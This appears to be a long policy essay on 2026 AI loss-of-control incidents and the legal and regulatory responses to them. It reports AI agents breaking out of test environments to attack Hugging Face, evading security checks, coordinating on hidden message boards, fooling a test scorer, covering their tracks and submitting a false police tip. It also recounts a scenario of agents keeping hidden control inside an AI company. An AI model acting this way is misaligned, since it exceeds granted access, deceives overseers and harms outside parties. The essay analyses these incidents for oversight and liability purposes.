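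Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, that the earlier search had missed. The company found it in August while preparing records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found nothing else as serious.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

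The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In July it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did the police very little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Filling in a web form takes no hacking skill, so an office that worries only about its most capable agents could overlook this sort of harm. A benefits agent would have access to many more forms.

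### Two on a scale of five

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, which IST had published in February, sets out a scale for events like these. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an approaching attack. Analysts decide beforehand which behaviours would worry them, then record each case. IST lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on where and how often these appear.

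| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread real incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
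| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, correction doesn't work, and harm is large |

On 6 August, IST placed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's first three cases and the British test at level 2. It did so because the behaviour had moved from test environments into live systems, and because all the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources, meaning that the agents had taken access nobody gave them.

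Level 2 looks low for the British test. IST identifies three indicators in it (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and having three in a single case is one of the marks of level 4. The agent's attempt to make its earlier activity look harmless resembles another level 4 mark. IST doesn't make clear whether a case needs all the marks of a level or only some. Level 2 is defensible if all are needed, since the incidents were not widespread and AISI found no harm, but the test belongs at level 4 if one mark is enough.

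IST also made its assessment three weeks before Wijk and colleagues described the falsified transcripts. A scale like this is most useful if somebody applies it again when the facts change, and if two analysts with the same facts would choose the same level, which they might not do here. All these events would probably fall in the lowest grade on the scale of Stix and colleagues.

### Locks, or what was behind them

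*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two communities that drew nearly opposite lessons from the summer's incidents. Most cybersecurity practitioners thought that companies had neglected basic precautions and that AI had reached no new milestone in capability. Much of the wider technology world agreed and called the companies negligent.

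Plenty of evidence supports the practitioners. In each case it examined, IST found that the testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and failed to reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) agreed with the practitioners on the main point, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues.

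According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained control of an internal system on 26 June and were using it to leave each other messages before their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It restarted on 7 July, and by the following evening the agents were communicating again.

But the same timeline shows where the practitioners' account falls short. OpenAI did respond, but the response worked for only about a day, because agents with impossible tasks still had reason to look for help. IST also reports, from OpenAI's disclosure in July, that earlier models had met the same obstacle that the agents got past to leave their closed environment, and had given up. The safeguard that stopped one model failed with the next, although nobody had changed it. Knight Capital's engineers did not have to plan for an order router that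 might become more persistent from one year to the next.

### Halfway to what?

After the investigation, Cotra was more alarmed than almost anyone. In a personal post that week, not written on behalf of METR, she said that compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

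Her reasons were the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their readiness to deceive. She thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. In her scenario, the hidden agents then draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems that might detect them. The company hands over more of its work until the agents in effect run it, and by then governments and armies may depend on the company's products.

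"Halfway" is hard to assess because nobody knows how many steps remain or whether they resemble the earlier ones. The July agents tried to fool a scorer to get a better mark on a test. They rarely wrote about hiding from people and did not prevent their own shutdown. A group of agents trying to take over a company would need a goal that persisted after the test ended.

In partial reply, Cotra notes that the agents were altering the same records that people read, so they could have targeted people if that had been useful to them. Some agents also acted for something beyond their own task. An agent that ends its run early so that strangers can learn how the scorer works is not trying to raise its own score. Wijk and colleagues report a more ordinary explanation from one OpenAI researcher, who said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Investigating this was outside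 their remit. If this explanation is right, the agents were loyal to the group because a habit from training carried over to cases where it was not meant to apply. That is less sinister than a conspiracy, but the habit would be just as useful to agents that did conspire.

### "Too confident"

Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between the two communities. They consider the incidents mainly a security problem, and they think control methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Unlike the practitioners, they say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that it will stay manageable only if companies invest in it as agents improve. They would spend additional money on control rather than alignment because they expect it to do more good. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

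They concede that their original essay paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were still developing and testing a model, before anyone outside had adopted it. They also say they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as hacking.

The first of these concessions matters most for the wider argument, because slow adoption was supposed to give society time. These incidents did not depend on adoption, since the agents reached outsiders from inside the companies and institutes testing them. A hospital that had never bought an AI agent could still have been affected if it had data on Hugging Face.

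Kapoor and Narayanan claim that the incidents support one of their predictions, the continuity hypothesis that there would be early warning of danger. They point out that the misconduct became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces", and that the public reacted fiercely.

The first part of that is right and supports their case. The remark about incompetence is more doubtful. The agents on the message board left traces everywhere, but they were not trying to hide from people, so their carelessness shows little about how well they could hide if they tried. There were early warning signs, but people were slow to find them or pass them on. Nobody noticed Anthropic's January case until August. In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as another message board, and Techdirt reports that the company seems to have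 known for months before outsiders made it public. A warning helps only if somebody receives it in time, and in 2026 the delay ranged from about three days to seven months.

### The five questions again

| Question | Hugging Face attack | British test | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim did the work pursue? | OpenAI's: a passing score, by means it had not authorised | AISI's: to solve the challenge, by means it had not authorised | Anthropic's: whatever task the model was working on |
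| Could those who carried it out refuse? | Yes, and a few did, but over 90% of those active joined | Apparently: when asked, the model called such an attack harmful, then attacked anyway | Probably, though in most of Anthropic's cases Claude worked around limits |
| Could anyone stop it in time? | No: the agents were inside for about two days | Partly: the maintainer refused the code | No: about two months passed |
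| Did it resist correction? | Agents evaded automated security checks but did not fight the shutdown | The agent covered its tracks when challenged | Nobody knew in time to correct it |
| Can anyone undo the result? | Hugging Face can cancel stolen passwords but can't recall private data | Mostly: AISI and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, removed what the agent left | Yes: the police can discard a tip |

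The first row supports the continuity view, because no agent in these incidents needed a goal of its own. OpenAI wanted high scores on ExploitGym and its agents pursued them, which Samuel would have called a subsidiary intention of the engineers. People also pursue goals that others set for them. In 2011, state investigators in Georgia named 178 educators at 44 Atlanta schools who had taken part in cheating on standardised tests, many of them by correcting their pupils' answers. They worked in groups and knew it was wrong, but did it because their superiors had set targets that some of them considered impossible.

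Some of the Atlanta teachers complained while the cheating was going on, even though their superiors punished people for complaining, and dozens confessed when investigators arrived. By contrast, agents with doubts relied on the message board instead of a conscience, and nearly all the agents they consulted there were copies of the same model with the same problem to solve.

Cutting the internet connection would have prevented nearly everything in the table, and engineers have known how to do that for decades. By the earlier test, these incidents were mostly different in degree, because they involved a familiar risk at a new speed. The British replay is the best evidence for something new. Institutions rely heavily on telling people the facts because they assume that most people will not knowingly harm a stranger for a test result. Mythos 5 had the facts and could state their moral significance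 when asked, but it attacked in every run until somebody wrote down an order not to, so giving it more facts would not have helped.

Cutting the connection is also less practical outside a laboratory. The benefits agent's job requires it to send email, read tax records and release payments. Its manager can narrow those permissions but can't remove them, and so has to depend on the agent's behaviour in a way that OpenAI and AISI did not.

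Courts convicted eleven of the Atlanta educators in 2015, but no court can try the 700 agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. Any penalty will have to fall on a company, and California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

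## Do the rules made for institutions cover AI agents?

California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws that do not mention AI. The state accuses the company of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, a charge the state has used against makers of lead paint. This approach fits the view that AI extends what institutions already do. If that view is right, governments can hold the institution liable and strengthen ordinary regulation.

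If agents are a new hazard, governments also need to limit how companies develop them, because courts can award damages only after harm has occurred. People who fear that institutions will stop needing humans have reason to want different laws, because a company can replace people with obedient agents without breaking any rule. They might ask governments to protect people's power directly, for example by reserving evictions and arrests for human officers or giving every citizen a share of AI profits.

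### How liability reaches a company

An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so suing it would achieve nothing. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement travel, the airline tried to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

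Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer, so its legal position is harder. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, but courts have not settled whether that rule extends to software. Product liability covers defective goods, and from 9 December 2026 a European directive will apply it to newly marketed software, but OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. That leaves negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

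The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. An owner is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose closing off the internet during a test costs $2 million, and a break-in would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of a break-in is 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should have paid for the precaution. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $500,000 and it need not have. Much of the argument about whether harm was foreseeable is an argument about *P*.

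According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, removed safeguards during testing, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that came before July help to prove that the attack was foreseeable.

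OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may not help it much, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand also held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though few of their competitors supplied them.

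*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each user the company had misled about safety, ten million users would bring the total to $25 billion. Deceiving the public could therefore cost OpenAI far more than losing control of its agents. The state also wants the company to surrender profits from the risky practices and change how it works. Those changes could prevent another attack.

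Florida's June suit over harm from ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, and alleges negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, according to PPC Land (2026). The case is not about AI agents, but personal liability puts pressure on a person, who can fear the consequences.

### Where liability stops

A victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face could find out because the agents left many traces. A family that gives up on housing support after the third request for documents may never learn that anything went wrong. California's supreme court faced a related problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sued its makers. Nobody could tell which company had made which pills, so the court allowed each maker to be held liable in proportion to its market share. But those women knew that they had been harmed and which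 drug had harmed them.

A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose only $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million a year. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend $1 billion a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would save society an expected $5 billion a year.

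Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers would sell enough of it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits brought against five AI companies, cites a warning in Anthropic's November securities filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American nuclear operators faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They now insure each plant and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about damage beyond that amount.

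Money cannot remedy some harms. Refunds could not bring back the men who died after receiving Robodebt demands, and if people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no court left to award damages. As a partial answer, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. If one in a hundred incidents of a certain kind would cause $500 billion in harm, a court could add $5 billion in punitive damages for each of the others. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could make payment impossible. However, nobody knows how to estimate the probability of catastrophe that this calculation needs. Even on an optimistic view of what liability can do, there is still a case for rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

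### Rules for the companies that build frontier AI

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act is binding and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

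| Rules | How they describe loss of control | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California | An incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York | Largely California's wording, which replaced a broader original | 72 hours |
| European code | A risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

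California therefore treats loss of control mainly as a cause of injury, whereas the European code treats it as a risk to assess even if nobody has been hurt. Nobody died or suffered physical injury in the Hugging Face attack, so it would not meet California's loss-of-control clause. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents tried to fool a scorer. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Lawyers could dispute whether a break-in aimed at getting a better score made such an incident materially more likely.

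New York's original bill would have covered the case more easily because it included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that provision when they aligned the act with California's.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) nevertheless describes Illinois's law as similar to the other two state laws. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

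Reporting deadlines generally run from discovery, so they do little about the delays that mattered most in 2026. Anthropic took seven months to find its January case, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that. SB 53 does at least make large developers look for problems, by requiring them to assess the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state regular summaries.

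These rules mostly bind developers, not an office that uses their agents. If the benefits office wrongly withheld $50 million a month, tenants would have to rely on welfare law and the courts, as Robodebt's victims did.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Testing only finished models catches some dangers too late. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The group wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

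Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-like access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this access for a team from METR, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their arrangements.

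| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Limited to agreed areas, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected records, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
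| What evaluators can disclose about this | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The restriction on publishing anything about internal-only models, which Transluce could still study, is the most troubling entry because about 95% of the July agents ran on an unreleased model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management, would receive the unredacted findings, but Hugging Face would not see them.

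Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. He thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like contract work.

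Giving reviewers better access can also leave the public with less of the review to read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. When METR later saw far more, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR was able to disclose this and published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgment on what it could not discuss.

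Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave.

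Independence would not solve everything, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Accountants, by contrast, check a company's figures against standards that took generations to develop. Until AI has similar standards, Cotra would rather have companies publish their evidence for many people to debate than have one auditor declare it sound.

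### Proposals to pace development

Amodei changed his position on slowing AI development during 2026. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pace development. Verification matters because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Even so, Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve safety.

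On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's idea.

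Suppose a model predicts a four-word passage one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that no company could go below without proving its safeguards.

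Perplexity is a single number that companies can easily calculate, and OpenAI had already published figures for its own models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

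That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better hacker without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage they had just slowed for safety. It would also repeat the mistake of the office that counts closed files. Several measures together would be harder to game, and inspectors could look for capabilities the measures missed, but rivals would take longer to agree on several numbers than on one.

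### Preparing for failure

Any limit also has to cover the companies that don't sign. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when somebody has a dangerous one. They favour a broad set of defences, including alignment, and consider resilience the most neglected. When a safeguard fails, a resilient society limits the damage and recovers quickly. For the benefits office, that might mean the backup payment program and independent records suggested earlier, and an appeals service that tenants can reach by phone.

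Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making preservation a goal in itself. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

Imperfect layers of defence can together prevent most damage. If a developer's controls stop 90% of attacks, a target's own security stops 80% of the rest, and backups undo 75% of the damage from successful attacks, only 0.5% of the original damage remains. This works only if the layers fail independently. An agent that can break through the first layer may well be able to break through the second, and backups can't make leaked data private again.

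Resilience also costs money, and California argues in its complaint that governments and businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. A levy on large developers could pay for defences in advance, which would also help when a lawsuit comes too late or the company can't afford the damages.

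### Do warnings about runaway AI protect companies?

Some critics think talk of AI escaping control diverts attention from the companies that build it. California's lawyers argue similarly, contrasting "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI with what they consider OpenAI's foreseeable negligence. If people blame an attack on a mysterious new mind, the company that built it can present itself as a fellow victim. It can also ask for rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow.

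In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported little sign that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. That doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, where time spent on superintelligence leaves less for competition law.

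The lawsuits suggest that a company's own warnings can be used against it. California cites OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the danger. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A company that has predicted a disaster will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Unfortunately, this also gives its lawyers a reason to advise it to say less about the risks in future.

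### Measures that every side can accept

Reporting near misses would serve all three views, provided companies had to report them even when nobody was hurt. Regulators would learn which companies are careless, researchers would learn how agents misbehave, and the public would learn how much work people have stopped supervising. But liability discourages reporting, because each report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and not a crime. AI companies could receive similar protection for promptly reporting harmless incidents, but remain liable for damage and for anything they hide.

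Closed networks for dangerous tests should be just as acceptable to both sides. Cybersecurity practitioners consider them a basic precaution, and people who fear misaligned agents want them because they don't depend on an agent's good behaviour. A law could require a developer that needs an open connection to have it monitored by someone who can cut it. Inspectors should have a legal right to the records of those tests, which would answer Gyges's complaint that a company can withdraw permission.

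For decisions that can cost people their homes or their liberty, governments could require an official who has the time to read the file and the right to refuse. On the continuity view, Robodebt is enough to justify this requirement. On the discontinuity view, the official is a check that does not share the agent's faults. The requirement also keeps the state dependent on somebody's consent, which matters to those who fear the state will no longer need people. The office in the earlier example would need 32 such officials. A ministry that bought the agent to save on staff will see them as a waste of money, so the legislature would have to set their number by law.
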